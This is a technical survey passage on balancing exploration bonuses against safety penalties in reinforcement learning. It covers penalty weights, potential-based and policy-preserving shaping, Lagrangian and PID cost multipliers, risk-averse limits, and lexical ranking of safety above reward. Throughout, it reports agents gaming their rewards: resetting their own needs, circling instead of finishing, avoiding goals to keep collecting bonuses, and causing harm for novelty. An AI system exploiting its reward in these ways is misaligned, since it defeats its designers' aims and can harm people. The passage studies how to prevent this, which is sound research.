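At a penalty of 0.1 per reset, an agent acting at random would accumulate about 9.1 in penalties over a full run, since it would press the reset about 91 times. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would learn the task at this penalty, but all 20 did. They learned more slowly than agents with no reset action, and 7 of the 20 still used the reset at least once per run on average.

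The agent was penalised for tampering with its own reward, which caused no physical harm. The results show that a modest penalty can stop an agent from exploiting a bonus, but they don't show how large a penalty would be needed to prevent broken vases or injuries.

Normalising advantages also changed what agents learned with the same weights. In one setting without the reset action, agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key in 9 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it. But normalisation helped agents trained on the task reward alone, which learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with it and in none without it.

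### What tuning can achieve

Tuning is easiest when the task never requires the penalised act. An agent can solve DoorKey without resetting its needs, so even a penalty of 1 did not stop it from learning. Pressing a block, however, requires contact, which an impact penalty can discourage. For such tasks, the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the bonuses from harmful behaviour but small enough that the agent keeps trying until it finds the task reward.

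Both limits may change as the agent grows more capable. The minimum penalty rises if the agent can reach more new places by causing harm, as when the robot learns to visit every spot behind the vase. The maximum may rise too, because an agent that finds the task reward sooner incurs fewer penalties along the way. A penalty that worked for a weak agent could then be too small for a stronger one. No published study appears to have measured how these limits change with capability.

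There is some evidence that different agents need different weights. When Malegaonkar and colleagues raised the weight on E3B from 0.003 to 0.03 in the invisible-path task, without the penalty, success rose from 30% to 48% for one network but fell from 18% to 13% for another. A weight of 0.1 stopped both networks they tried from learning, although they ran this test only once for each.

The right penalty can also change when the agent stays the same. In a simplified version of DoorKey, Metoyer calculated that the agent's best policy is to stop resetting its needs once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. When the needs grow four times as fast, the threshold rises to 0.035. A penalty of 0.02 would therefore be enough in the first case but too low in the second.

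Training can adjust λ automatically by treating it as a Lagrange multiplier, so the designer chooses a cost budget instead of a ratio. With a fixed ratio, the designer has to retune the weights whenever the agent or its environment changes substantially.

Capping the total bonus would make a fixed penalty more dependable. Suppose the bonus is never negative and adds up to at most B in a run, before it is multiplied by its weight β. A penalty above βB for each harmful act would then outweigh any bonus the act could bring, however capable the agent was. The task reward could still make the harm worthwhile, and a penalty that large might stop a weaker agent from learning the task.

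## Bonuses built to leave the best policy unchanged

A cap on the total bonus limits how much harm the bonus can make worthwhile. A designer can also build the bonus so that it cannot change which policy scores highest. The task reward and the safety penalty stay together as the base reward,

base reward = r_task − λ · cost

and the designer adds a bonus whose total comes out the same for every policy. Such a bonus can influence what the agent tries during training but not which policy is best.

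### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and at each step the agent earns

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns reward, and moving back loses it again.

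Suppose a robot drives in a loop through three squares with potentials 0, 3 and 6. Without discounting, it earns 3, then 3, then −6 for returning to the start, which adds up to zero. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. The discounted total, 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6, is also zero, so the robot gains nothing by driving more laps.

A bonus that rewarded only the increases would give the robot 6 per lap without discounting. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites an agent that exploited such a bonus. It earned reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever reaching it.

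On any route, the potentials in the middle cancel, because the agent gains each one on arrival and loses it on leaving. After N steps, the discounted total is

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

Every policy starts from the same state. In a task that never ends, the other term, the discounted potential of the latest state, shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. In a task that ends, the agent might choose to finish in a state with a high potential. Grześ corrected this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

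Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can alter the best policy in some environment.

The bonus can still speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several standard algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. A potential therefore acts as an initial guess that the learner can correct with experience.

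### Charging back an exploration bonus

Ordinary exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching an unfamiliar state but do not subtract that reward when it leaves. The robot that breaks the vase earns 0.1 for each of the six spots behind it and keeps all 0.6. These bonuses also depend on the agent's history, while the potentials in the original theorem depend only on the current state.

With potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the training program subtracts them all. For a bonus F received k steps before the end, the program subtracts F/γᵏ, which is larger than F to make up for discounting. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains a bonus of 0.6 behind the vase and loses it at the end, so the penalty for breaking the vase leaves it 0.5 worse off.

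Forbes and colleagues prove that PBIM preserves the set of best policies if episodes end and each bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. Count-based bonuses and random network distillation (RND) meet the second condition, but most empowerment bonuses do not because they depend partly on future actions.

Their more general method, generalised reward matching, or GRM, can charge the bonus back sooner. With a delay of D steps, the agent receives

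F′ = present bonus − (bonus from D steps ago) / γᴰ

and pays any remaining charges at the end. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, while a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. Other schedules also work if they charge each bonus back exactly once in total and never before the agent has received it. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based bonus that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

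The delay gives the agent time to follow the bonus before it learns that the bonus is worthless in the long run. If it learns this before solving the task, it may stop exploring too soon. A more capable agent might learn this earlier, which would make the bonus less dangerous but also less useful. Forbes and colleagues did not vary capability, so this is a guess.

### Tests with a locked door and a cliff

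The team tested these methods in DoorKey, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent also earned a bonus of β/n on its nth visit to a state within an episode, which could make it worth delaying the goal. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. If it has just reached that square for the first time, waiting counts as a second visit and earns 0.025/2 = 0.0125. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it would lose 0.01 by waiting and earn only 0.0025.

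The results fit this calculation. With the smaller bonus and lower γ, agents took 37.3 steps per episode with the ordinary bonus and 35.9 with none. With the larger bonus and higher γ, the differences were much greater:

| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Millions of training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 634.7 | Did not converge |
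| PBIM, normalised | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalised | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalised | 37.5 | 1.67 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 35.7 | 5.86 |

Episodes stopped after 640 steps, so agents that averaged about 635 almost never reached the goal. The normalised versions subtract the average bonus at each step. Without normalisation, the large deduction at the end can teach the agent that late parts of the task, including the goal, are bad. Both versions of PBIM preserve the best policy in theory, but agents learned to reach the goal here with only one of them.

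A second test combined an exploration bonus with a penalty. Agents had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal with a reward of 100. The penalty was 100 for falling off and 1 for each step. Agents without a bonus found the best route, which takes 13 steps, in about 500 episodes. Those with an ordinary RND bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. In the final tests, only the agents without a bonus and those using GRM with a delay of 1 consistently took the best route.

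The base reward included the penalty for falling, so this is close to a test of whether the bonus weakens a penalty's effect. But Forbes and colleagues did not report falls separately. The RND agents may have learned more slowly because they fell more often, wandered for longer, or both.

### Correcting the bonus only when it changes a choice

Long episodes make PBIM's final charge enormous. With γ = 0.99, a bonus earned at the start of a 4,500-step episode leads to a charge about 10¹⁹ times as large at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports charges of this size in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the PBIM agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point.

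GRM with a delay of 1 avoided this problem but scored significantly lower than an ordinary RND bonus. The team also tried shrinking the bonus to zero by halfway through training. Agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, or ADOPS, changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference. Critic networks estimate future base reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on base reward, the program limits its immediate bonus to

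L + B − γB′ − ε

Here L is the base reward the agent expects to lose by taking the action, B and B′ are the future bonuses it expects from its current state and the next state, and ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is at least as good as the current policy on base reward but the bonuses make it look worse, the program raises the action's bonus instead.

For the robot at the vase, L = 0.5. Suppose the safe route has no bonuses left, so B = 0, and five more spots follow the first one behind the vase, so B′ = 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the limit on the first bonus is just below zero. At that limit, the six spots together give slightly less than 0.5, so breaking the vase no longer increases the robot's return.

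ADOPS allows the total bonus to differ between policies. It also works without a fixed end to each episode and allows bonuses that depend on future actions. The proof assumes that the error in value estimates is bounded and that the learner does not settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. The first assumption matters for safety because cost critics tend to underestimate danger. If the critic underestimates the harm so much that breaking the vase looks better than sparing it, ADOPS will leave the bonus in place.

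The team trained three versions of ADOPS 20 times each in *Montezuma's Revenge*. All three scored higher on average than the ordinary RND bonus, and the best version's lead was statistically significant (p = 0.038). That version phased in the correction gradually because the critics are less accurate early in training, so the agent began with the ordinary bonus and almost no protection against it changing the best policy.

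### Potentials for what the agent knows

PBIM takes back the bonus at the end of each episode, although the agent still has the knowledge it gained. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, instead assign a potential φ to everything the agent has experienced during training:

F = γφ(history now) − φ(history one step earlier)

For example, φ could be 0.1 times the number of different spots the robot has ever visited. Ignoring discounting, breaking the vase for the first time lets the robot reach six new spots, for a net gain of 0.1. Each later breakage adds no new spots and reduces the total reward by 0.5. The bonus can therefore make one breakage worthwhile during training, but the best policy afterwards is to leave the vase intact.

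Lidayan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. For any margin ε, there is a point in training after which the policy that scores highest with the bonus is within ε of the best policy without it, because by then the potential has less than ε left to rise. The theorem does not limit how long training takes to reach that point. It also requires episodes of equal length, or a final reward adjustment that makes up for the missing steps when an episode ends early.

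One experiment tested the idea on an agent with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential equaled the number of different levers the agent had tried, the agent explored more and then settled on the correct lever. An entropy bonus, which rewarded variety in the agent's last ten pulls, made it keep switching between the correct lever and others.

In Mountain Car, a direct bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential preserved the best policy but did not help the agent learn. A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner. Rolling back down doesn't reduce this potential, so the agent can build up speed without a penalty.

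The same idea applies to training a program that itself learns new tasks. Any potential over the history preserves the best learning strategy, even a potential that can fall. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The program had ten pulls and had to find out which machine was better. Using a potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first sped up training. Rewarding those pulls directly taught the program to stay with that machine even when it was the worse one.

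Prediction error can rise and fall, so it does not meet the condition for ordinary training. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into two potentials, neither of which a noisy television can keep increasing. One measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed model, and the other measures the best accuracy the learned model has reached on a fixed set of examples.

### Requiring that the base reward not suffer

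Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation, or EIPO, leaves the bonus unchanged and restricts the policy instead. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, define the problem as

maximise J_base(π) + J_bonus(π) subject to J_base(π) = the highest possible J_base

where J is the expected total of each reward under policy π. The agent may seek bonuses only if this costs it no base reward.

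The highest possible base reward is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the base reward alone as a comparison. In the first policy's objective, EIPO multiplies the base reward by 1 + α. Training raises α when the first policy earns less base reward than the second and lowers α when it earns more. Each policy also learns from the other's experience, which assumes that the two behave similarly.

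Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with an RND bonus on 61 Atari games, where the base reward was the game score. On average, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on the score alone, compared with 49% for an ordinary RND bonus. Another method that kept two policies similar without the constraint did no better than an RND bonus with normalised game rewards, which suggests that the constraint was important. On games where RND had helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was too large to establish an improvement. Early results with a different curiosity bonus were less consistent.

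The exact constraint would guarantee the best possible base reward, but the algorithm only approximates that constraint. If the comparison policy is poor, matching it does not ensure good behaviour.

The constraint can also allow harm when two policies earn the same base reward. Suppose one earns 1 from the task without breaking anything, while another earns 1.5 from the task but loses 0.5 as a penalty for breaking a vase. Both have a base reward of 1, so EIPO would choose whichever earns the larger bonus, while potential-based shaping would leave them tied.

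### What policy invariance protects

Lidayan and colleagues describe a case of erosion that these methods could prevent. A robot that earns a bonus for varied actions could learn to destroy itself if the bonus outweighs the penalty for damaging its joints. With a policy-preserving bonus, the best policy would be the same as with no bonus.

For this to work, the designer has to put the penalty in the base reward. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the bonus and then applies PBIM to the result, the final step will cancel the penalty along with the bonus, and the harm won't reduce the agent's total reward.

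Even with the penalty in the right place, the agent may do harm during training, because the guarantee covers only the best policies. A robot using PBIM may break many vases before it learns that the subtraction at the end of the episode cancels the bonuses it got for breaking them.

Training may also fail to find the best policy. PBIM agents stood still in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in Metoyer's experiments with need-based rewards, agents failed to learn a task even though completing it earned the most reward. Even a policy that scores close to the best can do harm. If the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.5, a policy that scores 0.5 below the best may have broken one.

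Greater capability should help with some of these problems. For knowledge-based potentials, Lidayan and colleagues prove a limit on how much base reward the bonus can cost an ideal learner that plans k steps ahead. Compared with a learner that plans equally far without the bonus, it loses at most

2γᵏφ_max

over those steps, where φ_max is the largest size of the potential. With γ = 0.99 and φ_max = 1, the limit is 0.73 for a learner that plans 100 steps ahead, so the bonus could still lead it to break a vase immediately for no other gain. At 500 steps, the limit is 0.013, which rules this out. An agent that plans further ahead is therefore harder for this kind of bonus to mislead.

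But greater capability does not help if the penalty is too small. Suppose breaking the vase opens a shortcut that adds 0.6 to the task reward, while the penalty is 0.5. The best policy then breaks the vase with or without a policy-preserving exploration bonus.

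## Safety limits with adjustable penalties

A Lagrange multiplier lets training set the penalty weight λ to suit a cost budget d. With the exploration bonus on the reward side, the learner looks for a policy π that maximises

J_task(π) + βJ_bonus(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where each J is an expected total over an episode. Each round of this Lagrangian method has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the training program averages their cost.
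2. The program raises or lowers λ to max(0, λ + η(average cost − d)), where η is a step size.
3. The program adjusts the policy to earn more task reward and bonus, minus λ times the cost.

Suppose the step size is 0.01, the average cost per episode is 45 and the budget is 25. The multiplier λ rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per update. If each unit of cost brings the agent 2 in exploration bonuses, the bonus exceeds the penalty until λ reaches 2, which takes ten updates starting from zero. With 20 episodes per update, the agent incurs 9,000 units of cost over those ten updates, 4,000 more than the budget allows.

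### Lag and overshoot

A multiplier that starts at zero and keeps rising equals the step size η times the sum of all excesses so far. If harm brings the agent v in reward per unit of cost, the penalty cancels that reward once the sum reaches v/η. In the example, this is 2/0.01 = 200, which takes ten updates with an excess of 20. An agent with an excess of 40 reaches it in five updates but does the same total excess harm.

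A more capable agent could make this total larger. If it finds a way to earn 4 units of reward per unit of cost instead of 2, the total doubles. If the agent learned to reach a more rewarding hazard late in training, a multiplier that had settled near 2 would have to climb again.

A larger step size shortens the lag but increases overshoot. The multiplier λ keeps rising past 2 until the average cost falls to the budget of 25, and the policy takes time to change. By then, λ may be so high that the agent avoids even acceptable risks. The average cost then drops below the budget, and λ falls until harmful actions again gain the agent more reward than they lose in penalties.

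A fading bonus causes a similar problem. Once the bonus has gone, a multiplier of 2 may be much higher than necessary, and it can be slow to fall. If the agent does no harm, λ falls by 0.25 per update when the budget is 25. When the budget is 1, λ falls by only 0.01 per update and would take 200 updates to go from 2 to zero, and when the budget is zero, it never falls.

How fast the multiplier λ rises also depends on the optimiser. *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) updates it with Adam, which rescales each step. At the paper's learning rate of 0.035, a steady excess of any size raises λ by about 0.035 per update. Reaching 2 would take about 57 updates, and most of the paper's runs had only 50.

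A PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, can respond faster than the ordinary multiplier. It sets λ from the present excess, the sum of past excesses and the rate at which cost is changing, while the ordinary multiplier uses only the sum. If the controller adds 0.05 times the present excess to the multiplier in the example, this term contributes 1 immediately, and λ reaches 2 after five updates instead of ten. The term also disappears as soon as cost returns to the budget, which reduces overshoot.

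### Fixed and adjustable penalties compared

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compared these methods on six tasks built with the engine of the video game Doom. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and each experiment used five random seeds. The table gives the reward and then the cost for four tasks at the easiest level. The fixed penalty had a weight of 1.

| Task | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
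|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without carrying too much | 9.7 / 109.3 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 7.5 / 52.4 | 9.0 / 49.8 |
| Collect health items and avoid poison | 50.8 / 52.4 | 28.2 / 6.8 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 38.2 / 4.9 |
| Shoot enemies and spare bystanders | 78.6 / 41.1 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| Climb down a cave without injury | 243.4 / 475.6 | 237.7 / 0.7 | 147.2 / 45.0 | 231.5 / 43.9 |

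The target cost for the adjustable methods was about 50 in the weapons and cave tasks and about 5 in the other two, and both methods came close. The PID multiplier earned more reward and did less harm than the ordinary one in all six tasks at this level. Tomilin and colleagues say the ordinary multiplier failed to stay within the budget because it fluctuated constantly.

The fixed penalty was too weak to protect the bystanders but left most of the budget unused in the weapons task. But in the cave, it earned more reward than both multipliers and was safer. A multiplier falls while cost is under the budget, so the agent has little reason to avoid harm that the budget allows, even when the harm gains it nothing.

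The team also varied the weight of the fixed penalty. These were the resulting costs:

| Penalty weight | Health items | Bystanders | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 399.1 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 24.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 8.6 | 1.2 |

At a weight of 2, the agent in the health task collected nothing, while the agent in the bystander task still did too much harm. In the cave, almost all of the improvement came between weights of 0.5 and 1. The rewards reported for this sweep are less reliable. At a weight of 0.1, the health agent's reward is 94.9, far more than an agent earned without a penalty, perhaps because the team added back the whole cost instead of the weighted cost.

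The right weight also changed with difficulty. A weight of 1 gave a reward of 28.2 on the easiest health level but only 0.01 on each of the two harder ones, where the agent did almost nothing.

Adjustable penalties can also leave an agent stuck with a poor policy. A PID agent that trained only on the hardest health level for 300 million steps earned 6.7 on it. Another that split the same number of steps equally among the three levels earned 18.8 on the hardest, and both stayed within the budget. Better exploration might have helped the first agent, but HASARD includes no method with a novelty, surprise or empowerment bonus. Its results therefore show how multipliers respond when task reward conflicts with cost, but not how they respond when an exploration bonus fades.

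### Exploring as widely as the limit allows

*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) gives the agent no task except to explore within a safety limit. The agent tries to maximise state entropy, which is highest when it spreads its time evenly over all the states it could visit.

This kind of reward does not fade, so the penalty has to last too. Suppose an agent can divide its time freely among eight rooms, two of them dangerous. Its reward is the entropy in bits, minus λ times the share of its time spent in danger. The best policy then gives each dangerous room 2^(−λ) times as much time as a safe one. The agent spends 25% of its time in danger with λ = 0, 4% with λ = 3, and about 1% with λ = 5. The share never reaches zero, because entropy rises fastest when the agent starts visiting a place it has been avoiding. Any fixed penalty therefore leaves some time in danger in this example, and a budget lets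 the designer choose how much.

Constrained entropy maximisation (CEM) updates the multiplier from the actual cost of each batch, then changes the policy in small steps. Yang and Spaan tested it in five simulated environments with ten runs each. The CEM agent explored well and ended up within the cost limit, while an agent trained without the cost constraint explored widely but exceeded the limit.

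They also trained two agents that combined a multiplier with a reward for random actions. One also received a bonus for reaching states far from those it had already seen, which generally led it to explore more widely. Both agents explored less than CEM, but they still learned safe final policies. This is a fairly direct sign that a multiplier can keep an agent within a safety limit despite a novelty bonus. However, the agents had no task reward, and an agent may do a good deal of harm during training before it learns a safe policy.

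When CEM's policy guided a new agent learning a task, the agent earned high rewards quickly and stayed safe during training. Guidance from the unlimited explorer brought quick rewards but little improvement in safety, and guidance from an overcautious policy gave worse results than training from scratch.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, replace the multiplier with a quadratic penalty:

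k × (excess over the limit)²

The penalty is zero when harm is within the limit. Above the limit, each further unit of harm adds about 2k times the present excess, so the penalty responds at once and doesn't build up a total that could overshoot. But it leaves a small permanent excess. If each unit of harm earns the agent a reward of 2 and k = 10, the agent stops gaining from further harm only once harm is 2/20 = 0.1 over the limit.

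In a grid world, Wolf and colleagues compared this method with a tuned multiplier method over the last 1,000 rounds of training. The policy was no more than 0.1 over the limit in 97% of checks with the quadratic penalty and in 65% with the multiplier, whose policies oscillated around the limit. In a second task, where the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without leaving a stretch of track, the figures were 97% and 70%. Raising k from 1 to 100 in the grid world lengthened training from about 5,000 rounds to 10,000 but hardly changed how widely the agent explored.

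They also prove that the final policy explores nearly as widely as the limit permits, with a cost close to that limit. Earlier guarantees covered only the average over training, so a policy with a cost of 15 could offset one with a cost of 35. The new proof applies only to environments with finitely many states, and the agent needs about 64 times as many trial runs to halve the permitted error.

### Rare disasters and optimistic exploration

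Even a perfectly adjusted multiplier limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming used the standard Lagrangian method to train agents in a driving simulator, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. One agent averaged 17.0 over 50 test drives on roads of medium difficulty, but four of those drives exceeded the budget, three of them with costs above 100. The other four agents trained on these roads averaged between 193 and 255, so the method often failed to keep even the average within budget.

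*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem more simply with a maze. A short route to the goal has a cost of 2 if no guard is present and 20 if there is one. A longer route always has a cost of 4. A guard is present 15% of the time, so the short route has an average cost of 4.7, which satisfies a limit of 5. An agent with a limit on average cost took the short route in every run.

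A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. On the short route that average is 20, so only the long route is acceptable. But agents with this stricter limit often took neither route. They found the long route in 60% of runs, and in only 30% when the guard was present 10% of the time. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents explored too little because they overestimated the long route's cost.

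Their remedy, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), uses a separate policy to gather experience. Several critic networks predict reward and cost, and the disagreement between them indicates epistemic uncertainty. The exploring policy favours actions using

optimistic reward = average prediction + b × disagreement

optimistic cost = average prediction − c × disagreement

where b and c set the degree of optimism. It also lowers the penalty weight when the optimistic cost is under the limit and raises it when the cost is over. With a multiplier of 2 and a limit of 5, an optimistic cost of 4 gives a weight of 1, and an optimistic cost of 6 gives a weight of 3.

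With ORAC, agents found the long route in 100% and 80% of runs. Results were more mixed in a simulated robot task where the agent had to press the right button among moving obstacles. With a limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes, ORAC's cost was 9.6, compared with 11.9 without optimism. When the same limit applied to the worst quarter, both agents exceeded it, at 12.7 and 11.4.

Optimism about cost is risky while the agent is still learning. Suppose the critics predict a cost of 8 on average, with a disagreement of 2. With c = 2, the value used in the maze, the optimistic cost is 4, so the agent treats the action as within a limit of 5. Optimism lowers the estimate most where the critics disagree most, which is likely to be in places the agent has rarely visited. The team gradually reduces the influence of optimism to zero during training, and says that ORAC aims for a safe final policy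 but does not guarantee safe exploration.

### Remembering where harm happened

An ordinary multiplier also has less effect when the cost critic underestimates cost. The program updates λ from measured cost, but the policy chooses actions using the critic's predictions. If the critic predicts only half the true cost, a multiplier of 2 has the effect of 1. In the earlier example, λ would have to reach 4, which doubles the lag from ten updates to twenty. If the critic predicts no cost in an unfamiliar room, no multiplier will keep the agent out, and a novelty bonus will draw it in. Raising λ further would make the agent more cautious only where the critic already predicts cost.

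Gao and colleagues, who measured this underestimation, respond by adding an intrinsic cost near places where the agent has already done harm. Their program stores recent unsafe states in a memory, in a compressed form. It then compares the agent's current state with the most similar ones and computes

intrinsic cost = √(sum of similarities)

similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

An identical state has a similarity of 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.09. The intrinsic cost grows with the number of similar dangerous states in memory, whereas a count-based bonus shrinks as visits add up. The program adds the intrinsic cost to the cost that the critic learns to predict. Its weight rises when the critic's predictions are too low and falls when they are too high, so that the agent doesn't become needlessly cautious.

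Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations with similar rewards. However, the memory contains only past harm. It can discourage the robot from breaking a second vase in the same corner, and perhaps in one that looks similar, but it gives no warning before the first breakage in a completely unfamiliar place.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), an earlier method, searches automatically for a useful intrinsic cost. The goal was agents that never do harm. Cost is never negative, so an average of zero means no harm in any episode. Two standard algorithms kept violating a limit of zero even after training had settled. Setting the limit below zero stopped the violations for one of them but greatly reduced its reward, and made little difference to the other, a Lagrangian method.

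The agent received a cost only after entering a danger zone, which was part of the problem. He and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search to design an extra cost that could signal danger earlier. They started with 50 small networks, trained agents with each one, kept the best tenth and altered those at random to produce the next generation. Agents trained with the resulting cost committed no violations in any of the test environments and earned similar rewards. The search requires training many agents that do cause harm, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a real robot.

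### Novelty as a warning

Tetteh and Fleming also tried using novelty as a sign of danger, the opposite of paying a bonus for it. They measured novelty by random network distillation, scaled it to between 0 and 1, and added it to the multiplier's update for a simulated racing car:

(average cost − 25) + 0.01 × (average novelty − 0.5)

All six runs ended over the budget of 25, with costs between 29.8 and 86.9. These results provide very little evidence about novelty, because the new term had almost no effect. Average novelty stayed between 0.007 and 0.030, so the term was about −0.005 and loosened the budget very slightly. Even the highest possible novelty would have tightened it by only 0.005.

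The team also ran no matched comparison. Standard Lagrangian agents without the novelty term exceeded the budget in four of six runs on the same two tracks. None of the policies the team tested for progress completed the first stage of the route, and cost mostly reflected how far the car had travelled.

Even a much larger weight on novelty would not warn the agent at the moment it enters an unfamiliar place, because the program averages novelty over 20,000 steps and then changes the penalty for harm everywhere. Adding novelty to the penalty for each step would provide that warning, but a novelty bonus in the same reward would cancel some or all of it.

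## Ranking safety above exploration

With an adjustable multiplier, enough reward can still outweigh harm, at a rate that training sets. Lexical priority rules out this tradeoff by having the learner compare policies on safety first and consider reward only when they are equally safe. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.

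Let J_C(π) be the expected total cost, as before, and let J_R(π) include the weighted bonus as well as the task reward. Policy π ranks above π′ if

J_C(π) < J_C(π′), or J_C(π) = J_C(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′)

A weighted sum ranks policies by J_R − λJ_C instead. Suppose the robot has three routes to the dock. Each earns a task reward of 1, plus 0.1 for each new spot along the way.

| Policy | Broken vases | Task reward plus bonus | Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 |
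|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, one new spot | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Longer route, three new spots | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Longer route plus six spots behind the vase | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Breaking the vase scores highest under the weighted sum. Lexical priority rules that out, and the bonus then makes the longer route score above the direct one. A penalty above 0.6 would also protect the vase here, but only until the robot could reach more spots behind it. Under lexical priority, no finite bonus would lead the robot to break the vase.

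A designer can also rank the bonus below the task reward. Until the robot finds the dock, every policy it knows earns zero task reward, so the robot chooses among the safe ones by their bonus. After that, the bonus matters only when safe policies tie on task reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) suggest using extra rewards like this to guide learning without sacrificing the main objective.

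### When no single reward is enough

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask when a single number cannot represent a preference for safety. They start from the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to show that a rational agent maximises a single expected utility. One of these, Continuity, requires that for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms but not Continuity compares lists of numbers in lexical order.

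Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom called Safety First, which describes an outcome so bad that any gamble with even a tiny chance of it is worse than every safe option. Suppose the designer would like the robot to explore behind the vase if there were no risk of breaking it. Under this axiom, even a one-in-a-billion chance of breakage makes staying away better. No probability makes the two options equally good, so Continuity fails. Representing this preference takes two numbers: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

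When the exploration bonus and safety penalty are combined into a single reward, any finite penalty leaves some risks worth taking. If exploring behind the vase adds 0.6 to the return and breaking the vase subtracts 1,000, exploring there increases the expected return whenever the chance of breakage is below 0.06%. Capping the total bonus doesn't solve this problem, because a penalty larger than the cap deters the agent from actions that are sure to cause harm, but not from actions with a small enough chance of causing it.

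Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single number may be enough as a reward when the environment is known and fixed. If the smallest nonzero chance of breakage were 1%, a penalty above 60 would outweigh the 0.6. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes another way, compressing the less important value so that forbidden options always rank below permitted ones. For example, a program could squeeze every reward between −1 and 1 and subtract 2 for forbidden actions. The designer would still have to decide whether an action with a small chance of harm counts as forbidden.

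Lexical priority also differs from a limit on expected harm. The two give the same result when the limit is zero and a harmless policy exists. If every policy carries some risk, no policy meets a limit of zero, but lexical priority still selects the least harmful one. With a limit above zero, the best policy may have to act at random. For example, a robot allowed an average of one broken vase per thousand runs might earn the most reward by breaking the vase in a randomly chosen 0.1% of runs.

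Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexical problems with finitely many states and actions don't need this randomness, and that a single policy is best from every starting state. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts every objective, but their two-number measure leaves the probability of safety undiscounted, so the proof doesn't directly cover it. They also concede that objectives that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. A robot that ranked safety strictly first would never leave its starting place if moving were even slightly riskier than standing still.

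### Learning a ranked policy

The value-based algorithm by Skalse and colleagues keeps separate estimates of the future harm and future reward that follow each action. In each state, the agent

1. finds the action with the lowest estimated harm,
2. keeps every action whose estimated harm is within a tolerance τ of that one, and
3. picks the action with the highest estimated reward from those it kept.

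The reward estimates can also be based on the agent continuing to choose this way, so that they leave out rewards it could collect only by causing harm. The agent occasionally takes a random action, but less often as training continues.

The team proves that this algorithm finds the lexically best policy under five conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
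- The agent discounts later rewards, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The updates shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions.

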